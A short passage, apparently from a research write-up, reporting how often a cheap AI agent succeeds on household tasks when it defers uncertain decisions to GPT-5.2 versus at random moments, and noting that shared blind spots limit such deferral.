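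It is unclear how much of this comes from recognising doubt. In one pairing on the household tasks, the cheap model succeeded about 68% of the time alone, about 81% when it asked GPT-5.2 for help when it was uncertain, and about 77% when it asked at random moments. The statistical error on each figure is 1 to 3 points. An occasional decision by a better model may be enough to get an agent out of a loop, whenever it comes. The cheap model's uncertainty was also only a modest guide to its mistakes. It was higher for a bad action than for a good one about 70% of the time.

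GPT-5.2 on its own succeeded at about 78% of the household tasks, so deferring every decision to it would still have left more than a fifth of them unfinished. This kind of deferral also happens only when the weaker model is uncertain. A drone whose models all predict a 4% chance of a crash, because none of them includes ice, would not defer to the stronger model.
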